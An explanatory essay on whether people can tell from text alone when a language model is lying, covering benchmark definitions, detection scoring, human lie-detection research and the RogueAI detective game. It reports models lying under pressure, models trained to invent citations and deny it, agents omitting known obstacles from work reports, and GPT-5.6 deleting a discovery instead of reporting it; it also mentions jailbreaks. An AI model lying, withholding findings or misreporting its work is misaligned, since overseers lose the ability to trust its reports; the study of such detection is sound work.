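# Whether people can tell when a language model is lying from its text alone

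## What counts as a language model lying, and how detection is scored

Lie detection is the attempt to tell whether a speaker believes what they are saying. When the speaker is a person, the judge can often use their face and voice as well as their words. Language models now answer many of people's questions and sometimes state what they have reason to treat as false, and the reader usually has only the text. Researchers have tested how well people detect such lies in games, in persuasion experiments and on factual questions. The results depend heavily on how the researchers define a lie and what they count as detecting one.

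A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers first train it only to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. The model picks up many facts and many errors this way, but no particular habit of answering questions. Developers then tune it into an assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training shifts the language model toward answers that score well. Because the reward is based on human approval, the model can be rewarded for a false answer if people don't notice that it is false.

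### Lies and their neighbours

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Whether models believe anything in the human sense is disputed, so the paper uses a stand-in for belief, which is the model's answer to a factual question when nothing pushes it to mislead, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. In other experiments, researchers tell the model what is true. In practice, then, a model's lie is a statement that contradicts either the answer it gives when it has no reason to mislead or what it has been told is true.

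The condition S ≠ B compares a model's statement with its belief, not with the facts. If a model under pressure contradicts a mistaken belief with a true statement, it has still lied. This case is probably rare, but it shows why sincerity and truth need separate measurements. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computation held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The figures are out of date because the models are from early 2025 or before, but the distinction between sincerity and truth still applies.

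Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a kettle switches itself off when it boils dry. The shop has given the chatbot a product sheet, according to which the kettle has no such cut-off. The chatbot is lying if it answers that the kettle does switch itself off.

Now suppose a misprint on the sheet lists a cut-off that the kettle lacks, and the chatbot repeats it. The customer ends up with the same false belief, but this is an honest error.

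Or suppose there is no sheet, and the chatbot answers that a sensor cuts the power at 108 degrees. It made the sensor up, but nothing suggests that it knew the truth and concealed it, so this is a fabricated answer, often called a hallucination. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes a similar distinction, counting an answer as a lie only if the model knows the true answer and has some incentive to give a false one. OpenAI also separates the two in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its models, which has a chapter on hallucinations and a section on deceptive interactions with users under the separate heading of alignment.

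The line is much harder to apply to a single piece of text. Pearl (2026), in *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’*, reports that in one of six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a model made up a citation. This sounds like a typical fabricated answer, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, deliberately trained models to invent plausible academic references on AI safety and to deny it when asked. The policy appears openly in these models' private reasoning, but someone who sees only the bogus reference cannot tell which sort of model wrote it.

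A misleading omission contains no false statement. For example, when a customer asks whether a kettle is safe, a chatbot might praise its cool-touch handle and sturdy base but not mention that it has no cut-off. Current models do something similar when they report on their own work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, repeats the finding from the system card's summary, which refers to "known obstacles". The word "known" excludes cases where a model never noticed the missing file and so was merely ignorant. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page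 titled "Blocker Deception", which suggests that the company regards this sort of silence as a form of deception.

Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, cast models as autonomous research agents that had made and verified a dangerous discovery, such as a fast way of factoring large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. The agent had to report to an organisation and was told in the prompt that such reports often leak to the military. GPT-5.6 left the discovery out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of episodes it deleted the result and did not report it. The apparent motive, keeping the discovery from the military, is understandable, but the organisation would still get a wrong picture of what its agent had found, even though every sentence in the report might be true. Ren and colleagues exclude such omissions from their benchmark, as do most tests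 of lie detection, because judges can mark only statements that appear in the text.

Indifference to truth is another category. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit* (2005), used the word "bullshit" for speech by someone who does not care whether what they say is true. Unlike a bullshitter, a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. The chatbot would fit Frankfurt's description if it promised an automatic cut-off regardless of what the product sheet contained. The categories overlap when the sheet rules the cut-off out, because the pitch then contradicts what the shop told the model, and an experimenter would score it as a lie. Many fabricated answers probably fit Frankfurt's description too. To separate indifference from lying, one would have to change the facts and see whether the pitch changes with them, which a customer with one answer on the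 screen can't do.

Lastly, a user may ask for role play. If the customer wants a comic sketch about a crooked salesman, and the chatbot gives the salesman the line "Switches itself off, madam, every time", the chatbot hasn't lied, because the customer isn't meant to believe the line. Ren and colleagues therefore exclude obvious role play from their test, along with silly requests, such as asking the model to say that the Moon is made of cheese.

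### How researchers establish that a model lied

The most direct method is to assign the model a false position. *Can LLMs Lie?* does this through the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Some of these prompts are explicit instructions to mislead. Others give the model a job in which misleading helps, such as selling a product by any means. In persuasion experiments, the experimenter often picks a wrong answer and tells the model to argue for it. This method is convenient because the experimenter knows in advance which statements are false.

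A model may argue for a wrong answer without knowing the right one, in which case it isn't contradicting anything it believes. Cooney and colleagues guard against this in a test set they call Varied Deception. They ask trivia questions under a neutral prompt and keep only those the model gets right. Then they ask each one again under one of 64 prompts that induce lying or 64 that induce honesty. They acknowledge that some lie-inducing prompts, especially role play, may still lead the model to sincerely adopt the false belief for the length of the conversation, in which case the false answer is not a lie.

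*Can LLMs Lie?* defines the probability of lying as 1 − P(truth | lying intent), or one minus the chance of a correct answer when the model has been given a reason to lie. Read literally, this formula counts answers that are neither true nor false, such as refusals and gibberish, as lies.

Ren and colleagues use the other main method, which compares a model's statement under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. Each of their 1,500 examples starts from a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A human-written pressure prompt then puts the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient. Separately, the researchers ask the model about the same proposition three times in a neutral way, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions to check consistency. Another language model reads all the answers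 and records which version of the proposition each one supports, and a simple program compares the records. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, the model counts as having no belief. If it dodges under pressure, it counts as evasive. It counts as lying only if its statement under pressure clearly contradicts its neutral answers. The automatic verdicts matched the researchers' own on 86.4% of 150 hand-labelled examples.

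By this measure, ten prominent models of early 2025 lied in between 26.6% of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2). Comparing a model's answers under neutral and pressure prompts gives good evidence that it could have given the other answer, but weaker evidence about its state when it lied. The neutral answer comes from a different conversation, and a pressure prompt may change what the model treats as true as well as what it is willing to state. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts such as "new evidence suggests X" for this reason. They build intent into the scenarios by choosing tasks whose output someone could plausibly use to mislead an audience, and don't check for it case by case.

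Cooney and colleagues drop intent from their definition but have a stricter requirement for knowledge. The model must know that the statement is false in the same context where it makes it. They worry most about another method, in which researchers train a model to make false statements. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce a set output for a set input without asserting a falsehood. When Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models published by other researchers, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs that would make their false statements lies.

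So they trained 13 models of their own, all of which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. One of these treats every user as female. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb and cites the user's sex as the reason in its reasoning. When the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it writes in its reasoning that it knows and should deny it, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender. This is about the strongest evidence currently available that a model is lying, because the belief appears in its reasoning and also affects an unrelated task.

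Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires detecting the lie by some means, a problem Cooney and colleagues call circularity. A test set can therefore contain only lies that researchers know how to catch by some method, which excludes lies that leave no trace in any channel.

These doubts hardly matter if the question is whether people come away with false beliefs, but they matter a great deal if the question is whether a model's insincerity shows in its prose. When the model has no belief contrary to its statement, there is no insincerity to detect, so a judge's failure to flag the statement is little evidence that the judge is bad at detecting it.

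### What "from its text alone" leaves out

A person who judges a model from its text alone sees its answer and, in some experiments, its replies to their own questions. They aren't allowed to look the claim up. They don't see the hidden reasoning that many models produce before the visible answer, which would have shown whether the model was lying in the bakery example. They also don't see the model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, which some automated lie detectors use. Recognizing that a machine wrote a text is a different task from detecting a lie. Jones and Bergen (2025) gave participants that task in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to rate who wrote a news article separately from whether it was legitimate or fake.

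Restricting readers to the text alone is artificial in one respect, because they can still draw on what they already know even if an experimenter forbids search engines. This makes the scores harder to interpret.

### Scoring the judge

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can mislead badly. If 5% of statements are lies, a judge who calls every statement true is 95% accurate but catches no lies. It is better to report both the hit rate, which is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of truths that the judge calls lies. Some studies, including Cooney and colleagues', report balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of truths that the judge accepts. A judge who guesses gets 50% on that measure however rare the lies are.

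Both rates depend on how suspicious the judge is as well as on how perceptive. Many people have a truth bias, a tendency to judge statements true more often than they are, and it lowers hits and false alarms together. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), removes the leaning:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(40%) is about −0.25. In the model behind the formula, every statement gives the judge some impression of dishonesty, and lies give a stronger impression on average, by d′ standard deviations. The judge calls a statement a lie when the impression passes a threshold. Moving the threshold changes both rates but does not change d′, as long as the impressions from lies and from truths follow bell curves of equal width.

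A d′ of 0 means the judge is guessing. A judge with 60% hits and 40% false alarms has a d′ of 0.25 − (−0.25), or about 0.51 using unrounded values. A more trusting judge with 37% hits and 20% false alarms also has a d′ of about 0.51, so the two separate lies from truths equally well. Their accuracy still differs. If half the statements are lies, the trusting judge accepts about 72% of all statements as true and is 58.5% accurate, while the first judge is 60% accurate.

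Some experiments show the judge two speakers, one lying and one honest, and ask which is the liar. Here the formula is

d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

The √2 appears because the judge now compares two impressions that vary independently, and their difference varies √2 times as much as either one. A pair is still easier than a single statement because the judge can compare the lie with an honest statement. At a d′ of 0.51, the expected score is 64% correct on pairs, against 60% on single statements for a judge who leans toward neither answer, so raw percentages from the two designs are not comparable.

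None of this yet tells a reader what to make of a suspicion. For that they need to know how common lies are. Give the judge with 60% hits and 40% false alarms a thousand statements, of which 5% are lies:

| | Judge calls it a lie | Judge calls it true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Truths | 380 | 570 | 950 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 410 statements, and 30 of them, or about 7%, are lies. Before the judge's verdict, any given statement had a 5% chance of being a lie. That chance rises to about 7% if the judge flags the statement and falls to a little over 3% if the judge doesn't.

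The likelihood ratio gives the same result more quickly and works for single cues too. A cue is any feature of a message that a reader might take as a sign of lying or honesty, such as its length or a phrase like "I'm not sure". Its likelihood ratio is how many times more often it appears in lies than in truths. The judge's flag can be treated as a cue with a ratio of 60% to 40%, or 1.5. If the odds that a statement is a lie are 1 to 19, multiplying them by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 19, again about 7%. The ratio would have to exceed 19 to make a lie more likely than not. A judge with 95% hits and 5% false alarms would only just reach 19. A reader relying on cues with a ratio of 1.5 each would need eight of them in one message to exceed 19, and the cues would have to be independent of one another, which they seldom are in real prose.

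Many of the relevant experiments record whether people end up believing or choosing a false answer, without asking them whether the model is lying. This is only indirect evidence about lie detection. Suppose a model tells a hundred people that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and seventy reject the claim. Most of the seventy will have known that the capital is Canberra, so they rejected the claim without detecting anything in the text and would have done the same if the model were honestly mistaken. Conversely, a person who gives the false answer may distrust it but have no better one.

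Experimenters can reduce the problem by choosing questions that participants are unlikely to be able to answer, asking for an answer before the model's text appears, and including models that argue for the truth. If people resist true and false answers equally often, they are being generally wary. This doesn't show detection, just as a high hit rate doesn't when the false alarm rate is equally high. If they resist false answers more often, some of the difference may still come from half-remembered facts, or from flaws in the argument that would be there even if the model were sincere.

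## How well people detect human liars, from manner and from words

In psychologists' usual experiment on lie detection, volunteers make true or deliberately false statements about their own opinions or about events they took part in, and strangers judge whether each statement is a lie. The experimenter knows what the speaker believes, and the judges can seldom draw on half-remembered facts, two conditions that are harder to ensure when the speaker is a language model. The judges have the speaker's words and, usually, the speaker's demeanor, meaning their face, voice, posture and manner of answering.

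### Slightly better than a coin

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 206 reports dated between 1941 and 2005. In these reports, 24,483 people without special training or equipment judged 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed 16 people who spoke for just under a minute. Judges were right about 54% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, since most experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths.

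They judged 61.34% of truths correctly but only 47.55% of lies (47% in the paper's abstract). The hit rate is therefore 47.55% and the false alarm rate 38.66%, which gives

d′ = z(47.55%) − z(38.66%) ≈ −0.06 − (−0.29) = 0.23

Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each group of judges and got a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22, so the benchmark for detecting human liars is a d′ of about 0.2. Judges called 47.55% of lies and 38.66% of truths lies, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.23. If 5% of statements are lies, a judge's suspicion raises the chance that a particular statement is a lie from 5% to about 6%.

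Accuracy varies little between studies. The best group averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but scores vary most when they are based on few judgments, and Bond and DePaulo think the occasional high score is most likely due to chance.

Some experiments had different judges watch, hear or read the statements. Judges did worse with silent video than with sound alone, video with sound, or a written transcript, and accuracy did not differ significantly among the last three. Across all the studies, accuracy was 50.5% for silent video, 53.0% for sound alone and 54.0% for video with sound. The evidence on transcripts is thinner, with only ten comparisons against silent video, but it suggests that people reading a chatbot's answer lose little by not seeing a face. However, a transcript of speech may contain hesitations and false starts, which composed prose lacks.

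Professional experience doesn't help much either. In 20 comparisons, police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others whose work exposes them to lies were no more accurate than people without such experience who assessed the same statements. Across the wider set of studies, the professionals were a little more suspicious, judging 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for everyone else. American courts still tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanor.

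Judges also cannot tell when they are right. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) reports an average correlation of 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy across 18 groups, which is not significantly different from zero. Greater confidence was associated with a tendency to believe people. Judges were also more confident when the statement was true, whether or not they believed it, so they may have picked up slightly more than their verdicts show.

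### Weak cues or wrong cues

Two common explanations for these results are that liars give few signs of lying and that judges look for the wrong signs. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for perception in general, can be used to compare them. In this model, judges can only infer honesty from cues. Each cue has a validity, which is its correlation with actual lying, and a use, which is its correlation with judges' verdicts. Both range from −1 to 1.

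People's accounts of how they spot liars seem to support the wrong-cue explanation. In a survey of 58 countries, averted gaze was the most common answer in 51, and gaze is nearly worthless as a cue. But people may not know what they actually respond to. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) therefore measured which cues judges' verdicts followed, in 153 groups of speakers, rather than relying on the judges' own accounts. They took data on the validity of the same cues from a 2003 review by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, which covered 158 possible cues in 120 studies. Some of the results are below. A negative number in the validity column means that the cue is more common in truths, and one in the use column means that judges treat it as a sign of honesty.

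| Cue | Validity | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker seems competent | −0.02 | −0.59 |
| Account seems inconsistent or ambivalent | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Account is plausible | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Voice sounds uncertain | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Account is detailed | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Speaker is friendly | −0.18 | −0.35 |
| Speaker averts gaze | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Judges mostly read cues in the right direction but rely on them far too heavily. Across the 57 cues for which Hartwig and Bond had both figures, validity (how strongly a cue is linked to lying) and use (how strongly it is linked to judges' verdicts) had a correlation of 0.59, but the average strength was 0.09 for validity and 0.25 for use. Gaze influenced verdicts less than most people's own accounts suggest. The worst mismatch in the table is for how competent a speaker seems, which influences judges about as strongly as any cue but has almost no validity.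 That validity figure comes from only three groups with 90 speakers in all, so it could easily be wrong. Still, apparent competence is a worrying cue to rely on with a language model, whose prose usually sounds competent whether or not its answer is right.

In DePaulo's review, the median difference between liars and truth-tellers on a cue was 0.10 standard deviations. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* that the two groups therefore overlap by 96%. A judge who set the threshold halfway between the two groups' averages on such a cue would flag 52% of lies and 48% of truths, a likelihood ratio of 1.08. If one statement in twenty were a lie, it would take 37 independent cues of this quality, all pointing to a lie, to make a lie more likely than not.

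Hartwig and Bond put the two explanations into one equation. A judge's accuracy, as a correlation between verdicts and the truth, is the product of three things: how well the cues predict lying, how well the cues predict the judge's verdicts, and how closely the two predictions agree. Their estimates are

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.21 sounds better than 54% because it measures accuracy against the spread among judges, but both describe the same performance. The last factor would be low if people used the wrong cues, but it is the highest of the three. The main constraint is the first factor, 0.36. In studies of other kinds of human judgment, the corresponding figure averages 0.80. Even if judges combined the cues perfectly and with complete consistency, making the last two factors 1, accuracy would rise only to 0.36.

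Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 rather than measuring it, so it is less certain than it looks. They divided 0.21 by the other two numbers, though all three come from different sets of studies, and assumed that whatever the cues fail to predict about lying is unrelated to whatever they fail to predict about verdicts. If the two are slightly related, as they are in other fields, the figure falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Use of the wrong cues would then matter a bit more, but weak cues would still be the larger problem. The calculation also covers only the cues researchers recorded, so a text could contain a useful pattern that they missed.

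### Truth-default theory

Weak cues explain why judges can't tell lies from truths, but not why they err towards belief. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this tendency with truth-default theory. He argues that people presume others are honest until something, such as a contradiction or an obvious motive, prompts them to consider a lie. Levine at first thought of this truth bias as lazy thinking, but later came to see it as adaptive, because most of what people tell each other is true and checking all of it would make conversation impossible.

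Most experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths, which makes the habit of believing people look worse than it would if most statements were true. At the rates Bond and DePaulo reported, accuracy would rise from 54% to almost 61% if 95% of the statements were true, though a person who believed every statement would score 95%.

Levine has an unusual explanation for the few points by which judges beat chance. He argues that most people lie well, but a small minority lie so badly that they usually give themselves away. Bond and DePaulo's figures show roughly how large that minority would have to be. If judges catch every transparent lie and flag all other lies as often as they flag truths, 38.66% of the time, then about one lie in seven must be transparent to produce a hit rate of 47.55%. This is possible, but the averages would fit equally well if every lie were slightly detectable. Testing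 which explanation is right would require checking whether different judges keep catching the same few speakers.

The difference could matter for language models, because a single model answers millions of people. If Levine's account applied to models, most readers might catch a given model's lies or, more probably, hardly any would. The human average of 54% would not describe either case.

For everyone else, in Levine's account, believability is mostly a personal trait. Some people come across as honest and others don't, because of a combination of 11 behaviors and impressions that have little to do with whether they are telling the truth. Bond and DePaulo report that judges watching silent video believed 54% of speakers who had no particular reason to care about being believed, but only 47% of those who did. They think that judges imagine a liar as someone tormented by guilt, and that an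 honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved can look the same way. Most liars don't feel tormented, so they go unnoticed. The effect of motivation disappeared when judges only heard the speaker, which again suggests that the stereotype is largely visual.

### Written statements

The closest human parallel to reading a chatbot is judging what a stranger has written. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked 986 people online to describe something they intended to do the next weekend. Each person then described an activity that another participant had planned but they had not. Writers could earn £2 if a later reader believed this second, false description. After removing poor answers, the researchers had 1,536 statements, half of them false.

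They then recruited 2,040 judges, who each read one statement and received £0.50 for a correct verdict. The judges knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer the bonus. Of the 510 who worked without help, 46.47% were right, which is not significantly different from guessing. Only 98 (19.22%) accused the writer of lying, and 40 of those accusations were correct. The hit rate was therefore 16% and the false alarm rate 23%, which gives a d′ of about −0.26. The negative sign is probably noise, but the results provide no evidence that readers could tell which statements were lies.

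Von Schenk and colleagues also trained a classifier on the statements, using BERT, an older language model from Google, and tested it on statements left out of its training. It classified 66.86% of them correctly, catching 80.78% of the lies and wrongly flagging 47.06% of the truths, for a d′ of about 0.94. So the text contained a usable signal that the human judges failed to use.

The nature of the signal is less clear. The classifier had learned from about 1,200 labelled examples of the same exercise, while the judges had no such training. Every writer also wrote the true statement first and the false one second, and took the false plan from someone else. The classifier may have learned to recognize a second attempt at the task, or the way people describe a plan that isn't theirs, and neither would help much in detecting other lies.

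Von Schenk and colleagues attribute the reluctance to accuse to the social harm a false accusation does, both to the accused, who gets called a liar, and to the accuser, who has to answer for it. People who are bad at detecting lies are therefore safer keeping quiet. The payments in the experiment fit this explanation well. Half the statements were false, so a judge who was guessing would expect to earn £0.25 with either verdict, and would lose nothing on average by giving the writer the benefit of the doubt. But the results would look much the same if the judges believed statements by default, and the experiment had no condition in which an accusation was harmless.

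The behavior of some other judges suggests that accusing is the difficult part. Another 510 saw the classifier's verdict without choosing to. When the verdict was "true", 87% went along with it, but when it was "lie", only 40% did. Judges in a further group could buy the verdict for £0.05. About a third did, and 85% of those who got the verdict "lie" made the accusation. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that an algorithm may let people shift responsibility for an accusation, although people who pay for advice are presumably the most inclined to trust it. If the social explanation is right, readers might be less reluctant to accuse a chatbot, which has no bonus or reputation to lose, but they would still need a way to tell when it is lying.

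### Content, context and evidence

The main argument against this pessimism is that judges do better when they ignore manner. Verschuere and colleagues ran nine studies, mostly with written statements or transcripts, in which they told people to rate a single feature and ignore everything else. In two of these studies, 338 people read true and false alibis. Those who judged honesty however they liked rated the two kinds almost the same, with a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Those who rated only how detailed each alibi was gave the true ones much higher scores, with a difference of 1.11 standard deviations.

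Averaging each alibi's ratings and applying a cut-off from the other study classified 65% to 67% of alibis correctly, against 50% to 52% for the free judgments. These percentages are for pooled verdicts, so a lone reader would probably do worse. In two later studies, judges who rated detail alone were right 59% and 66% of the time, against 54% and 59% for judges who considered detail along with other cues. The extra cues seem to have reduced the benefit of using detail.

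This seems to conflict with Hartwig and Bond, who concluded that teaching people about cues helps little because they already use roughly the right ones. Perhaps both are right, and the instruction to ignore other cues is what helps. The choice of material matters too, since detail has a validity of only −0.20 across the literature, and Verschuere's alibis must have suited the rule unusually well. Liars give less detail in an alibi because they have no memory to draw on and because each detail they add could be disproved. Neither reason clearly applies to a language model, which can make up a sensor that cuts the power at 108 degrees as easily as it can copy a true specification.

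Other methods use information from outside the statement. Levine reports that in everyday life people discover most lies afterwards, from a confession or from evidence, and very few by watching the speaker. He also finds that judges do better when they know the context of a statement. Evidence can also help during an interview if the interviewer holds it back at first. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which all the suspects had touched a briefcase and some had also stolen a wallet from it. If the interviewer first revealed that the suspect's fingerprints were on the briefcase, both guilty and innocent suspects gave a plausible reason for having touched it, and judges couldn't tell them apart. If the interviewer first asked whether they had touched a briefcase, the thieves often denied having been near it, which the fingerprints contradicted.

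The contradiction exposed the thieves, and an interviewer without the fingerprints would have had nothing to compare the denial with. Questioning alone can even backfire. People are more likely to believe the same answer when they have heard someone question the speaker, but they are no better at telling whether it is true. Levine calls this the probing effect.

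## Questioning two models to find the one that lies

The most direct test of whether asking a chatbot more questions helps people tell if it is lying is a detective game described in *RogueAI* (2026), by Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues. Players at an Italian science festival questioned two chatbots, both running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to find out which had committed an offence. The players knew that the game allowed exactly one of them to lie. They could ask each chatbot up to four questions, and neither chatbot saw the other's conversation. Players then "shut off" the one they thought was the liar and learned whether they were right.

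The three cases concern an insulting email sent from the festival's account, the theft of a university's bank passwords, and a villain who robbed a research facility while disguised as a superhero. The player sees a short case file and no other evidence. The guilty chatbot's prompt describes what it did and lets it lie, mislead or change the subject. The innocent chatbot's prompt forbids it to lie. If the guilty chatbot denies the act, it contradicts what it has been told is true, so the denial is a lie by the definition used for models in general.

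The guilty chatbot in RogueAI doesn't have to lie, though, so the trick that solves the riddle of the two guards doesn't work. In the riddle, one guard always lies and the other never does, so a traveller can find the safe door by asking either guard what the other would say. The study also doesn't check whether the guilty chatbot lied in each session. If it dodged every question, the player had to identify it without any lie to detect.

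### How the players did

Players started 467 sessions and reached a verdict in 415. They picked the liar in 235 of these, or 56.6%. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 61%, so they probably did a little better than guessing. The interval treats every session as independent, but players could replay the game, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

Because players chose between two chatbots, the formula for pairs applies:

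d′ = √2 · z(56.6%) ≈ 1.41 × 0.167 ≈ 0.24

This matches the average for people judging human liars, although the confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.41. A judge with this sensitivity and no bias toward either answer would be right about 55% of the time when judging one chatbot at a time.

Players were right 59.9% of the time in the email case, 55.4% in the bank case and 46.7% in the superhero case. Candussio and colleagues attribute the last figure to the villain having to maintain a false identity as well as lie about the facts. But players were right in 43 of only 92 superhero sessions, and the differences among the three cases are not statistically significant (p = 0.14). These figures also leave out 93 sessions for which the case is unknown, in which players were right about 62% of the time.

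Players who asked more questions weren't more accurate overall. Those who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time, almost exactly the overall average. Accuracy peaked at six questions, but only 36 sessions ended there. Further questions may still have helped, because players chose when to stop. Those who spotted something early could stop early, which would leave the harder games to the players who used every question.

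### What they asked

The most common approach, used in 64.8% of sessions, was to ask both chatbots nearly the same questions. Players who were right had repeated their questions only slightly more than those who were wrong, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In 42.9% of sessions, players asked about specific facts, such as access logs or the time of the offence. They were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% in the other sessions. Both chatbots have the facts of the case, and the player has nothing to check their answers against, so both can easily give plausible answers to a factual question. A few players tried a version of the two-guards question and were right in 16 of 28 sessions.

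In 37.1% of sessions, the player accused a chatbot directly, such as by telling it that it was lying. Accuracy was 50.6% in these sessions and 60.2% in the rest. Candussio and colleagues suggest that accusers had already settled on a suspect, and that the accusation gave the liar a chance to deny it convincingly. This would resemble Levine's probing effect. But players may also accuse a chatbot when they have run out of ideas, in which case the game was already difficult and the accusation didn't make it harder. The gap of 9.5 points has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 19 points, and it is the largest of several comparisons, so it may be partly luck. Still, it makes sense that an accusation would be uninformative, because innocent and guilty chatbots will both deny it.

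Questions that disrupt the model's act might work better. Jones and Bergen had people chat with a human and a model at the same time and decide which was the human. The model was lying, in a sense, since it had instructions to pass as a person. Online participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 75.5% of games when it had a persona to play. Judges did best when they said something strange to see how the other side would react, or used "jailbreaks", messages meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies. RogueAI makes jailbreaks harder because its prompt tells both chatbots to treat whatever the detective writes as a question and never as an instruction. Even when a jailbreak works, it gets a confession without requiring the judge to notice anything about the lie.

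### Traces in the liar's answers

Candussio and colleagues compared 2,269 answers from the guilty and innocent chatbots and found small differences in style. They looked for hedges, words or phrases that mark a statement as uncertain, using a list of 19 Italian expressions such as "forse" (perhaps) and "non ricordo" (I don't remember).

| Average per answer | Guilty chatbot | Innocent chatbot |
|---|---|---|
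| Question marks | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Hedges | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Answers with at least one hedge | 29.8% | 16.6% |
| Words | 70.7 | 75.1 |
| Ellipses ("...") | 0.024 | 0.004 |

All of these differences except the one in ellipses are statistically significant, but the study's tests overstate the evidence. They treat every answer as independent, when answers from the same chatbot in the same session will tend to be alike. Even so, the guilty chatbot was almost twice as likely to hedge in a given answer, and it used three times as many question marks, which suggests that it often deflected a question by asking one back.

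The lying chatbot hedges in 29.8% of its answers and the truthful one in 16.6%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. In the game, each chatbot starts with a 50% chance of being the liar, and one hedged answer raises that to 64%. Outside the game, the starting chance is usually much lower. If one chatbot in twenty were lying, one hedged answer would raise the chance from 5% to about 9%.

These marks probably don't come from lying itself. The guilty chatbot has instructions in its prompt to "divert" if the player asks how it sent the email or what it was doing at the time of the theft. An instruction to change the subject would produce vague answers and counter-questions even if every sentence were true. In the bank case, the innocent chatbot is also embarrassed that it broke down on the evening of the theft, and should mention this only if the player asks about that time. This probably made some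 honest answers sound evasive and the two chatbots harder to tell apart.

Candussio and colleagues then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to pick the liar from the number of words, hedges, question marks and ellipses in each chatbot's answers. It was right in 75.6% of sessions that it hadn't been trained on, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.98. The difference in question marks carried the most weight and the difference in length the least. Picking the chatbot that used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time, or in about 17 more sessions than the players got right.

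### Did the players ignore the signal?

Candussio and colleagues conclude that the liar left a reliable linguistic signature and that players seem not to have used it. They may be right that players paid little attention to style, but the evidence is indirect. They analysed the questions players asked and whether the verdicts were correct, but did not test which features of the answers those verdicts depended on. In lens-model terms, they measured how valid the cues were but not how much players used them. A direct test would be to count how often players chose the chatbot that had hedged more, or asked more questions back, including when that choice was wrong.

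The players' score doesn't settle the matter either, because some use of the signal would produce a score like theirs. Suppose a player asks each chatbot one question, picks the one that hedges, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. At the hedging rates in the table, this player would be right in

50% + (29.8% − 16.6%) / 2 = 56.6%

of games. The exact match with the real players is a coincidence, but it shows how little a valid cue is worth over a couple of answers. Counting hedges across four answers from each chatbot would raise accuracy to about 66% if the answers were independent, so players who used all their questions did leave something unused. They could have ignored hedges altogether, or noticed them and given them too little weight.

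The regression also had a large advantage because, for each test, it was trained on about 330 sessions labelled with the right answer, and so was fitted to how this particular liar tended to write. A player saw one game, or perhaps a few, and learned who the liar was only after giving a verdict. Players had no reason to expect in advance that the liar would write less, and could just as reasonably have expected it to over-explain. The rule of picking the chatbot with fewer words also relied on information players lacked, since the researchers tested it after finding that the liar wrote less. Hardly anyone would notice a gap of four words in answers of more than seventy. The fairest comparison would be with people who had first studied a few dozen labelled games.

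The game's results are harder to apply to ordinary reading because the game could read answers aloud, so some players may have judged by ear and been unable to compare wording closely. Players could not identify the liar by its voice, because the game assigned each voice to a position on the screen, regardless of the role of the chatbot there.

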